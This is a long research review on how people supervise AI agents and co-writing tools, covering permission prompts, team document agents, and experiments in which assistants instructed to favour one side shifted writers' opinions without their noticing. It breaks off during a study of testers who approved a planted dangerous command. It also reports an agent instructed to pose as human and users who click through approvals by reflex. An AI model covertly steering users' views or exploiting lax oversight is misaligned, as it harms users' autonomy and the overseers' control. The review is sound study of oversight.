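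But developers who gave agents more autonomy more often approved actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they used more safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. This looks more like partly giving up control than changing how they supervise. It doesn't settle the question, because a developer who follows the whole run has less need to study each request, and all of these answers are self-reported.

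Anthropic could probably settle much of this with logs it already has. Useful measurements would include how often people interrupt the agent in auto-approved sessions alone, and how long after a mistake they do it. The delay would help show whether people are monitoring, because someone who is watching should stop the agent soon after it goes wrong, while someone who has looked away will find the problem late or not at all.

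### Choosing in advance where to step in

People can also decide before the agent starts which parts of the work they will do themselves, so they don't have to interrupt it at the right moment. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor for scientific researchers that works this way. A researcher highlights a question in their project notes, and the agent proposes a plan in the document, with steps such as finding papers and summarising their common themes. The researcher can rewrite, add or delete steps and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. When the agent reaches a step assigned to the researcher, it waits.

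The researcher can run the whole plan or go one step at a time. They can correct a step's result, for instance by removing an irrelevant paper, before the agent builds on it. If a change to one step makes later steps pointless, the agent replaces them. The plan can change as the researcher learns more, which addresses Wang and Lu's complaint about systems that treat the structure of a task as fixed.

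Sixteen researchers used both Cocoa and a chat window with the same underlying agent to work on open questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (median 4 out of 5, against 3 for chat). Ratings for ease of use (4 for Cocoa, 4.5 for chat) and general usefulness (3.5 for both) did not differ significantly between the two, but a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest difference.

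People spent 54.1% of the session inspecting output when they used the chat window, compared with 33.6% in Cocoa. They spent 15.2% of their time in Cocoa editing results and carrying out steps themselves, compared with 3.1% asking the chat agent for revisions. They still left most of the agent's plan as it was, editing 28 of the 86 steps and reassigning 15.

Developers want similar pauses from coding agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. People tended to ask for a pause where they had seen agents go wrong. Of those who had stepped in because a run was using too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when a run used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. These pauses reduce the need to watch an agent but don't remove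 it, because they can't catch problems that nobody foresaw.

Most participants in the Cocoa experiment gave every step to the agent. Some were curious how it would do, and one said they didn't have enough time to do steps themselves. Seven participants then used Cocoa on their own projects for a week and kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions, close reading and working out what was new about their research. One often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation, and they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before.

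The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and people might trust a current model with more work. But people also had reasons besides distrust to keep work for themselves. One of the nine doctoral students whom Feng and colleagues interviewed before building Cocoa didn't want to automate reading and tinkering, because that was where new ideas came from.

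## What changes when a team puts an agent in its shared document?

When one person works with an agent, the person who asks for a change usually decides whether to keep it. In a team, one writer may ask the agent for a paragraph, a second may accept it, and a third may find it in a section they thought of as theirs. Few researchers have studied this. Lehmann and colleagues cite a survey of 115 AI writing tools, none of which supports several people writing together with AI.

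### Fourteen teams and agents that could only comment

Lehmann and colleagues gave their prototype to 30 people in 14 groups for a week. Most were students or academics, and in all but one group the members already knew each other. Nine groups used it for a writing project of their own, and the other five wrote an essay about AI in daily life.

The prototype resembles Google Docs, with two additions that everyone in the team can see and change. One is a set of profiles that give each agent's name, role, expertise and skills, which the software passes to the language model as instructions. The other is a task list, which stores instructions that the team can run again. A person can start a task with a button or set a trigger for it, such as nobody typing for two minutes or the last person leaving the document.

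A writer selects a passage, tags an agent in a comment and says what they want. The agent answers in the same thread. Anyone on the team can then add the answer after the passage or replace the passage with it. The new text appears in teal, and people can edit it before they press "approve", which makes the change final and closes the comment. When a task covers the whole document, the agent chooses which passages to comment on.

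### Agents with owners

The teams created 39 agents. Although anyone could edit any profile, the logs contain only 11 later updates, 10 of them by the agent's creator. Likewise, 88% of the 67 tasks that people added to the list were for an agent that the same person had created. Most of the logs cover 13 groups because one group accidentally used the prototype outside the study's setup.

In the interviews, members of all but two groups described agents as belonging to whoever had made them. One person said of a partner's agents, "I considered his agents to be him. Kinda." People said they knew what to expect from an agent they had written, and they wanted it to keep matching their style. Another person would have disliked coming back to find their agent changed.

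However, team members did use each other's agents. They tagged them in comments and accepted or deleted what the agents wrote, and some people designed an agent with the whole team in mind. In practice, teams treated an agent's output as shared even though they treated its profile as private.

Lehmann et al. conclude that teams treated the agents as tools rather than colleagues. People often used them for jobs like checking grammar and preferred to start them manually. Only 7 of the 67 tasks had an automatic trigger, and people started tasks manually 113 times. One participant avoided automatic tasks because "I merge and I control it", and members of that participant's group pointed out that an agent can't take responsibility for a mistake. Only two participants wanted the agents to show more initiative.

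The prototype ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and most of the complaints were about long-winded output. A team might well give more work to a current model. The agents also couldn't write in the document, which made it hard for them to seem like co-authors. But the reasons people gave for leaving each other's profiles alone had little to do with model quality, so I expect that habit to last longer than the distrust.

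### Why people ignored comments they hadn't asked for

Agents running tasks wrote 376 of the 468 comments in the documents, but only roughly 4% of the agents' comments led to an accepted change. People accepted 152 suggestions, of which 136 responded to a person's comment and 16 came from a comment that an agent had started. A person had usually started the agent's task, but nobody had asked for a comment on that particular passage.

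Lehmann and colleagues give two explanations. The agent's answer to a person's comment appears where that person is already working and addresses something they have just thought about. A task that covers the whole document can scatter comments over pages nobody is looking at, and some participants felt overwhelmed and ignored them. Some replies also opened with chatty phrases that would have gone into the text along with the draft.

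The timing fits this account. People accepted answers to their own comments after about two minutes on average, and answers to a teammate's comment after about an hour. They accepted the 16 agent-initiated suggestions after 40 seconds on average, and never later than about two minutes. It seems that people would come back to a suggestion if a colleague had wanted it, but an agent's own idea had to catch someone's eye at once. (With only 16 cases, this is a tentative reading.)

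*DocuTeam* (2026) found a similar result with a system where several agents discuss a draft. When the discussion was tied to a specific part of the document, participants found the ideas easier to apply and used an average of 12.3 messages, compared with 9 in the baseline system.

In Lehmann and colleagues' study, 7 of the 30 participants (23%) did not feel in control of the text. The agents couldn't change the text, so the feeling must have had another cause. Teammates may have contributed to it, since someone other than the person who had asked accepted 48 of the 136 requested suggestions. But the study had no comparison group, and some people may feel this way in any shared document.

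### What colleagues can see

In this prototype, the whole team could read each request to an agent. Google Docs and Overleaf, an editor popular with scientists, keep a writer's prompts private, so co-writers only see new text appear. Joshi and Yeh (2026), in *Show Me Your Prompts!*, tested whether writers would mind more openness. Eight pairs wrote short persuasive essays with GPT-5.4 Mini, taking turns to write and watch. Depending on the condition, the watcher saw nothing of the prompting, a label marking the AI's text, the prompt and the original wording after the writer accepted the result, or the whole process live.

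All 16 people ranked seeing the prompt after acceptance first or second and seeing nothing third or fourth. Joshi and Yeh found no significant difference in comfort, though they had suspected that privacy would make writers more comfortable. But the partners knew each other and had little at stake, so an employee might feel differently about a manager reading every prompt.

Private prompting can also leave a team with more material than it can check. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes a pilot at Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Three teams of four researchers had 100 minutes to produce a scientific paper using Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT, mostly in separate sessions. Observers logged 33 interactions with the AI. The teams accepted one result outright and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision about the other 27.

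Those gaps don't prove that nobody checked the output, because people may have decided privately or the observers may have fallen behind. But all three teams complained that they couldn't take in what the AI produced, and one stopped using AI to design its experiment. Every team wanted to work through the stages together next time instead of in parallel. Because the deadline was so short and no team worked without AI, the pilot can't separate the effect of private sessions from that of time pressure.

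Bringing the AI into a joint session doesn't guarantee better work. Sankaran and Banerjee summarise a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap, in which some pairs talked a document through and then had Copilot draft it from the transcript. Those pairs' documents scored almost 5 points lower on a 22-point scale, although differences in session timing and in who dropped out make the cause uncertain.

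### Swapping a colleague for an agent

The largest experiment, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), randomly assigned people to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report with either a human or an AI agent as a partner. The final analysis covers 2,234 people, 1,258 of whom worked with an agent. Each pair had 40 minutes, a chat window and a live editor in which both partners could write text and choose or generate images.

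The agent ran on GPT-4o. Every ten seconds, the software prompted it to choose between writing a message, editing the text, changing the image and waiting. It could do everything a person could except submit an advertisement, and it was instructed to get its partner's agreement before each action. It was also instructed to pretend to be human, but 94.5% of its partners recognised it as an AI.

People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people with a human partner. Some of the extra messages were probably replies to an agent that kept asking for permission. Agents wrote 58% of the text, measured in characters, compared with 50% for human partners. People kept about three quarters of the agent's text and changed or discarded the rest.

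People also gave the agent more to do once they liked its work. Its share of the writing was 6.6 percentage points higher in the three minutes after a person first praised the agent than in the three minutes before. Praise for a human partner had no such effect.

The productivity result depends on what one counts:

| | Two people | Person and agent |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | 3.9 | 5.8 |
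| Advertisements per team | 7.6 | 5.8 |

People paired with an agent each produced 50% more than people paired with another person, but the human pairs still produced more in total. Both partners in a human pair also had to confirm each submission, which made submitting harder. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much more a person produces with an agent than without any partner.

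A separate group of 1,168 people rated the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Advertisements made with an agent scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images, and their wording was more similar to one another's. Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them about 4.9 million times. The two groups of advertisements did not differ significantly in click rate, cost per click or the time people spent reading the report. Advertisements with better-rated text got slightly more clicks, and Ju and Aral estimate that this raised the click rate of the human-AI advertisements by about 1%. That estimate relies on a correlation between ratings and clicks, whereas the comparison between the two kinds of team is randomised.

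The text advantage and the image disadvantage may both have changed since the pairs did their work in October 2024. The shift from typing to giving instructions seems more likely to persist, because people have even less reason to type when the agent is more capable.

### When more collaborators make the result worse

Real teams often have more than two members, and experiments with them are expensive, so some researchers use language models to simulate the people. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) provides an environment for this, where people and agents share a workspace and can act at any time. The software notifies everyone when the shared document changes, and either side can send a message or wait. The tasks are planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a paper and analysing data.

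Ninety-nine real users also worked with an agent in the environment, over 150 sessions. They preferred the joint result to what an agent produced alone in 66–86% of cases, depending on the task. Between 21% and 32% of their actions were direct changes to the workspace, and most of the rest were messages. In a smaller comparison with 20 sessions per task, 70% preferred this arrangement to strict turn-taking. But the agent, which ran on GPT-4o, communicated badly in 65% of the 150 sessions, for instance by not saying what it was doing or when it had finished.

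Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, used the simulated version to vary the team's size and organisation. They ran 1,482 sessions on 38 archaeology problems, such as finding the century in which house sizes and the number of daggers fell together for the second time. The agent worked alone or with one or two simulated colleagues. One colleague had instructions to focus on the data and the other on the meaning of the question. DeepSeek V3.2 played every role.

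In the structured version, the team first wrote down who knew what, who was responsible for what and what evidence the answer needed. It then decided which actions needed approval and from whom, and the software blocked those actions until the chosen member approved them. The table gives the average score for the final answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Team | No added structure | Shared record and approvals |
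|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | – |
| With data colleague | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| With research colleague | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| With both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Without the structure, the team with two colleagues did worst, even though its members exchanged the most messages. In one session, both colleagues gave advice, but nobody had the job of checking the agent's method, and a wrong criterion went into the final answer. In the structured session on the same problem, the colleagues checked the choice of data and the reasoning before the agent could write its answer.

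Neither the shared record nor assigned approvals were enough on their own for the larger team. It scored 0.69 with only the record and 0.64 with only approvals that the researchers assigned in advance. Adding structure also took more time, since messages in the larger team rose from about 6 to 18 per session.

These differences are less certain than the averages suggest. The standard errors for the larger team's two scores are 0.06 and 0.05, so if the scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

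$$\sqrt{0.06^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.08$$

The improvement of 0.13 is about 1.7 times that. The comparison is probably somewhat more reliable because the teams worked on the same problems, but the gap between the structured team (0.76) and the agent alone (0.71) could easily be due to chance.

The simulation may also understate what extra colleagues contribute. A human archaeologist would bring knowledge that the agent lacks, but the simulated colleagues were copies of the same model with different instructions. They could read the chat but not the full history of what the others had done, which a real team can often look up. Shao and colleagues still found that simulated and real sessions fail in broadly similar ways, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between how often each type of error occurred in the two. The simulations are therefore useful for choosing what to test on people, but they don't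 show that the same approvals would help real teams.

### Control, division of labour and quality

The four main studies measured different things, so a good result in one can't make up for a gap in another.

| Study | Control felt | Division of labour | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmann and colleagues | Asked directly | Who created agents, ran tasks and accepted text | Readability score only |
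| Ju and Aral | Not reported | Messages, edits and share of the writing | Ratings and field results |
| Shao and colleagues | Satisfaction only | Share of people's actions made in the workspace | Ratings, and comparison with an agent working alone |
| Kotalwar and colleagues | No real people | Simulated members' actions and messages | Score against a reference answer |

The share of the text a person writes is a poor measure of how much control they have. Ju and Aral's participants wrote less when they worked with an agent, but only they could submit the result. In Lehmann and colleagues' study, some participants felt they lacked control even though a person had to approve every change. Neither study recorded how carefully people read the agent's text before accepting it. None of the four studies measured whether the agent shifts writers' opinions or their sense that the text is theirs.

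For a team setting up a shared document now, the finding about approvals is the most useful one to test with real people. Many workplaces already require sign-off from a fixed person, which resembles the version in which the researchers assigned approvals in advance. In the larger simulated team, assigning approvals this way hardly improved the score until the members had also agreed on who knew enough to check what.

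## Do writers still decide what the text says?

A writer who accepts or rejects each suggestion controls which of the agent's words go into the document, but the agent can still introduce ideas that may end up in sentences the writer types. Most of the evidence on this comes from autocomplete, which is simpler than an agent and offers to continue the text whenever the writer pauses. It suits research well because a log can record every keystroke, suggestion and acceptance.

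### Assistants that favour one side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on the early OpenAI model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

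People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also affected a survey that followed. 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The researchers report the size of such differences as

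$$d = \frac{\text{mean with the assistant} - \text{mean without it}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

which came to 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. These are small effects. If opinions followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.22 would mean that a random user of the favourable assistant held the more favourable view in about 56% of pairings with a random person from the control group, where 50% would mean no effect.

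Laziness explains only part of the result. People with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Those who finished in under 160 seconds favoured the assistant's view most strongly, but even people who spent four to six minutes on their post favoured it significantly. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view, and 30% of those who didn't, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

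Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the task because they worried that people would feel committed to their answers. Instead, they asked people afterwards what they had thought before the task, and the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too. The comparison between groups is still sound because the researchers assigned people at random, but it can't show which people changed their minds.

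Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues fixed this in a larger follow-up, reported by the news site PsyPost in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose autocomplete favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete, and their views shifted less. So the new information in the suggestions can't explain the whole shift.

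In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each of them wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows how long the change lasts.

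In the first experiment, about 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, yet their opinions also shifted. The size of their shift is uncertain because they chose for themselves whether to accept suggestions. But a count of accepted suggestions would have shown no influence on them.

### Why did warnings fail?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people before they wrote, and others right afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Neither message reduced the shift in their views. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. About three quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

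Warnings can work when the AI argues openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. A short notice that such models can be told to persuade, and may present information selectively, cut the change in opinion by about half. Also naming the side the chatbot would take had no detectable additional effect.

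One likely reason for the difference is that a forewarned person can recognize a chatbot's argument as someone else's and resist it, while an autocomplete suggestion appears as the second half of the writer's own sentence. Psychologists have also found that people partly infer their beliefs from what they have just said or written, so a warning doesn't help much if they write the suggested sentence anyway. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because neither team tried the same warning in both settings.

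### How suggested ideas get into self-written text

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues analyzed the logs of 1,291 people from the 2023 experiment. They also gave 19 new people the writing task and interviewed each one using a replay of their session.

People who used the assistant took on average 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. A suggestion was on their screen for 109 to 112 seconds of a session that lasted about 250 seconds, so much of the time they saved on typing apparently went into reading suggestions. Interviewees said that a suggestion often arrived before they had finished thinking, and that they then stopped working out what they wanted to say and started checking whether they agreed with it.

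It took little for writers to agree with a suggestion. One person had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". Another read the first four suggestions in full, then began accepting them with the tab key before reading to the end. People often added a story from their own life to a claim the assistant had supplied. Even rejected suggestions sometimes influenced the text, because some people used their next sentence to argue against them.

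The interviewees still felt in control. One saw in the replay that the text had drifted from a neutral starting point but was comfortable with that because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back".

In the logs, the odds that a topic such as addiction or loneliness appeared in an essay were about 4 times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. For the text people had typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence because the model continued whatever the person had just written, so someone who brought up loneliness unprompted would then have seen suggestions about it. The comparison between the two assistants is more reliable because the researchers assigned them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about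 staying connected.

### What ordinary assistants do to a writer's meaning

Researchers built the assistants in these experiments to be biased, but most people use tools that aren't deliberately biased. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested three ordinary models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with three political proposals, and for each one listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A model then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion.

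Writers changed the model's paragraph in only 23% of cases, mostly in small ways, and preferred it to their own in 63%. Readers who did not know about the AI judged the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8). Most writers had said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Röttger and colleagues then warned a new group about such effects, once before they edited the text and again before they chose a version. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it.

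The writers may still have been paying attention, since someone who reads a paragraph closely and agrees with it has no reason to edit it. The study also uses the writer's own paragraph as the standard, but a clumsy paragraph can misrepresent its author's opinion. In about half of the cases where writers preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

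*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found a shift towards neutrality instead. The study asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them a chatbot. Among the 27 who had it write much of the essay, the share of neutral essays was 69% higher than in the control group. These 27 also said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone.

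The two results may differ because the model in Röttger and colleagues' study always received the writer's position, whereas someone who just asks a chatbot whether money brings happiness will probably get a balanced answer. The 27 heavy users had also chosen to rely on the chatbot, and people with weaker opinions may have been more likely to make that choice.

A second part of the study avoids that problem because nobody chose how to use the AI. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars and had three small commercial models revise them, using the expert comments the students had received. The models changed the essays' content more than the students had, and they pushed different essays in the same direction. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could change the argument. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving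 cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The corrected version said that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is nearly the opposite. A writer who expected only grammar corrections could easily accept that change.

### Whose text is it?

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) defines *psychological ownership* as the feeling that something is one's own, regardless of who legally owns it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) compared this feeling with the name people put on a text. Thirty people each produced four postcards from New York and posted them on a website. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, picked a third from three AI versions, and received a fourth ready-made.

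People felt that all three kinds of AI postcard belonged more to the AI than the postcard they had written themselves did. Yet for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 people named the AI as an author, and most signed with only their own name. The researchers call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect. People felt more in control when they edited a postcard than when they picked a version or received one, but editing didn't significantly increase their sense of ownership. With 30 people and a limit of 30 words, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

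In a second experiment, an AI wrote postcards for 96 people, but some of the postcards supposedly came from a human ghostwriter. The mismatch was larger for those postcards, because people felt more strongly that the text belonged to the ghostwriter. People evidently bring to AI an existing habit of signing someone else's words.

Writers may also forget what a co-written text says. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), those who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling them. Some effects persisted when they later wrote without help.

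In a comment on that study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticize its small sample, the reproducibility of its analyses, its handling of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in its reported results and its lack of transparency about procedures. The small sample and inconsistent reporting affect the findings on recall and ownership, but the problems with the brain recordings don't, because those findings came from asking people. People plausibly remember less of a text they didn't compose, but this study alone can't establish how much less, and it doesn't show that AI damages the brain.

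### What helps writers keep a text their own

Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI so that he knows the initial idea is his. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this practice. The model changed how readers saw the writer by about 10 points on average when it worked from a rating or a list of reasons, and by 5 to 6 points even when it reworked the writer's full paragraph.

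In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, 28 people with access to the chatbot either ignored it or used it mainly for information and advice. Their essays and their ratings of voice and creativity resembled those of the control group. But these people chose how to use the chatbot, so the similarity may not be due to limiting it to advice. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that attaching an AI's comments to specific passages improves writers' sense of agency and ownership.

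*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that people felt more ownership of a story when they had written a longer prompt for it. Earlier experiments that it reviews also linked ownership to effort. People felt less ownership when the AI acted as the writer than when it acted as an editor, and more when they worked suggestions into the text by hand than when the software inserted them.

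Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people are more likely to see a system as a contributor of content when it suggests phrases than when it suggests single words. This is a reason to expect longer suggestions to have more influence on what a text says, but the opinion experiments described here can't confirm it because they didn't vary suggestion length.

Writers can feel that a text is their own without having chosen what it argues. Bhat and colleagues' interviewees made the assistant's claims their own by adding personal stories, which probably makes borrowed ideas harder to recognise. A tool could make writers feel more ownership by giving them more to do, while still choosing their topics for them.

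### Is this different from having an editor?

Human editors cut arguments, suggest better ones and sometimes rewrite whole pages, but people don't usually conclude that the author has lost control. A writer may also delegate the wording on purpose. Someone writing in a second language, for example, may care much more about the argument than about who chose the words. Writers also discard many suggestions. About a quarter of the people with an assistant in the 2023 experiment accepted none, and the teams in Lehmann and colleagues' study ignored nearly all the comments they hadn't asked for.

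Writers don't lose control every time they accept an AI's sentence, and changing their mind after reading a good argument isn't a loss of control either. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models with students revising their own work, and people naturally edit their own sentences lightly, so the comparison doesn't show that AI is worse than a human editor.

Delegation, however, requires writers to know what they are handing over. A person who asks for better grammar has not agreed to a different conclusion. Most people in the autocomplete experiments didn't realise that the assistant was favouring a side, whereas an author can usually tell when an editor with strong opinions is doing so. Discarding suggestions protects writers less than it seems to, because opinions shifted even among people who accepted none.

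AI assistance also differs from human editing in scale. Human editors have different tastes, so their influences partly cancel out across many writers, while a few models now help a very large number of people. In Röttger and colleagues' study, readers' impressions of the AI-assisted paragraphs were more alike on 22 of 29 measures, and the three models never changed an impression significantly in opposite directions. Public debate could become more uniform even if each writer is content with the result.

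### Which measures show that a writer was engaged?

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Words kept | Who supplied the wording | Whether the writer read it, or whose idea it was |
| Edits made | That the writer worked on the passage | Whether an unedited passage was read, or the main claim considered |
| Feeling of control or ownership | How the writer sees their role | Whether the suggestions led them |
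| Opinions before and after, against a control group | Whether the assistant changed the writer's views | Whether a good argument or unnoticed drift did it |
| Recall of the text | That the content got the writer's attention | Who thought of it |

A writer's recall of the text and substantial edits to it, such as replacing a reason or reversing a claim, are the best signs of engagement. Testing recall of the argument works better than testing recall of exact phrases, because people forget the wording even of texts they wrote alone. The share of words kept is a very weak sign of engagement. Opinion surveys measure influence rather than engagement, since a writer's views can change or stay the same whether or not they paid attention.

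A keystroke log can show who raised an idea first, which none of these measures can. If loneliness appears in the writer's typing before any suggestion mentions it, the idea was the writer's, but if it appears only afterwards, the suggestion may have prompted it, or the writer might have thought of it anyway. It would help to separate these cases if writers listed their points before switching on the assistant. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study all made such a list, so comparing it with the paragraphs they approved would show how many of the writers' reasons the models dropped and how many reasons the models added.

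## Do permission prompts keep a person in charge of a coding agent?

Permission prompts let a developer refuse a command before it does something that can't be undone, but people seem to use this power badly. Claude Code users approve nearly every request, and in the largest experiment so far, most people approved a clearly dangerous command. Since August 2026, Anthropic has by default given most of these decisions to a second AI model.

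### From a prompt for everything to no prompts at all

A developer who asks Claude Code to find out why a test fails and fix it may have to answer a dozen prompts or none, depending on the permission mode. The table lists the five main modes, based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | What the user sees | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files | A prompt before most edits and commands | Sensitive work |
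| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands in the project folder | Prompts for other commands | Code the user is reviewing anyway |
| Plan | Reads and explores, but doesn't edit the code | A written plan to approve or send back | Exploring a project before changing it |
| Auto | Most things, after a second model has checked the riskier ones | Notices of blocked actions and few prompts | Long tasks |
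| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Almost no prompts | Isolated containers and virtual machines only |

Containers and virtual machines are isolated environments that keep mistakes from affecting the rest of the computer. A sixth mode, meant for automated scripts, blocks any action that would otherwise need a permission prompt.

The user can change modes with a keystroke or from some of the prompts. A prompt for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can include an option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode, which means fewer prompts. When approving a plan, the user chooses whether to continue in auto mode or check each edit by hand. They can also send the plan back or rewrite it in a text editor before the agent starts.

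Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for what it can do (the sandbox mode) and when it has to ask for approval (the approval policy), according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A sandbox is a barrier that the operating system puts around a program. In a project under version control, Codex normally starts with permission to read, edit and run commands inside the project folder, but without network access. It asks before going beyond those limits. A user can also make everything read-only and turn the prompts off, so that the agent never asks for approval but can't change any files.

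Claude Code has a sandbox too, but the user has to turn it on, so in manual mode the prompt is often the only thing that can stop a bad command from affecting the developer's files. By default, Codex lets the agent work freely within a set area and prompts the user before it goes outside that area. Codex also has a setting that removes both the sandbox and the prompts, which OpenAI advises against.

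### People approve commands and reject plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, concludes that many users click through prompts by reflex.

The 97% can't establish that by itself. Suppose a person never refuses a harmless request. If *d* is the share of requests that deserve a refusal and *s* is the share of those that the person notices, then

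$$\text{rejection rate} = d \times s$$

A 3% refusal rate could equally come from a careful person who gets 3 bad requests in every 100 and refuses them all, or a careless person who gets 30 and refuses only 3.

Plans probably deserve more objections than commands because they contain many choices on which a developer may have a view. Developers reject a plan by telling the agent to keep planning, so a good part of the 39% may be requests for a better plan. Even so, the figure suggests that Claude Code's users read and object when they can judge what they are shown, which fits the interruptions at finished plans in the SWE-chat logs.

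Most command prompts interrupt other work and explain little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks the usual prompt, a raw one-line command, as the least informative kind of request, and diffs and plans as the most informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

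Developers differ in how carefully they say they read permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. People who approve most requests could therefore still be paying close attention to the few that matter, provided they recognise them.

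Wu and colleagues found that 64% of their 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully read the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without close review. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

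Many people have also removed prompts altogether, as the rise in auto-approval among experienced users suggested. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Any replacement for prompts has to be compared both with this behaviour and with a person reading each request.

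### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

For a study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment made for the study, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

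The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The rest of the table follows from Anthropic's counts of the disagreements in each direction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

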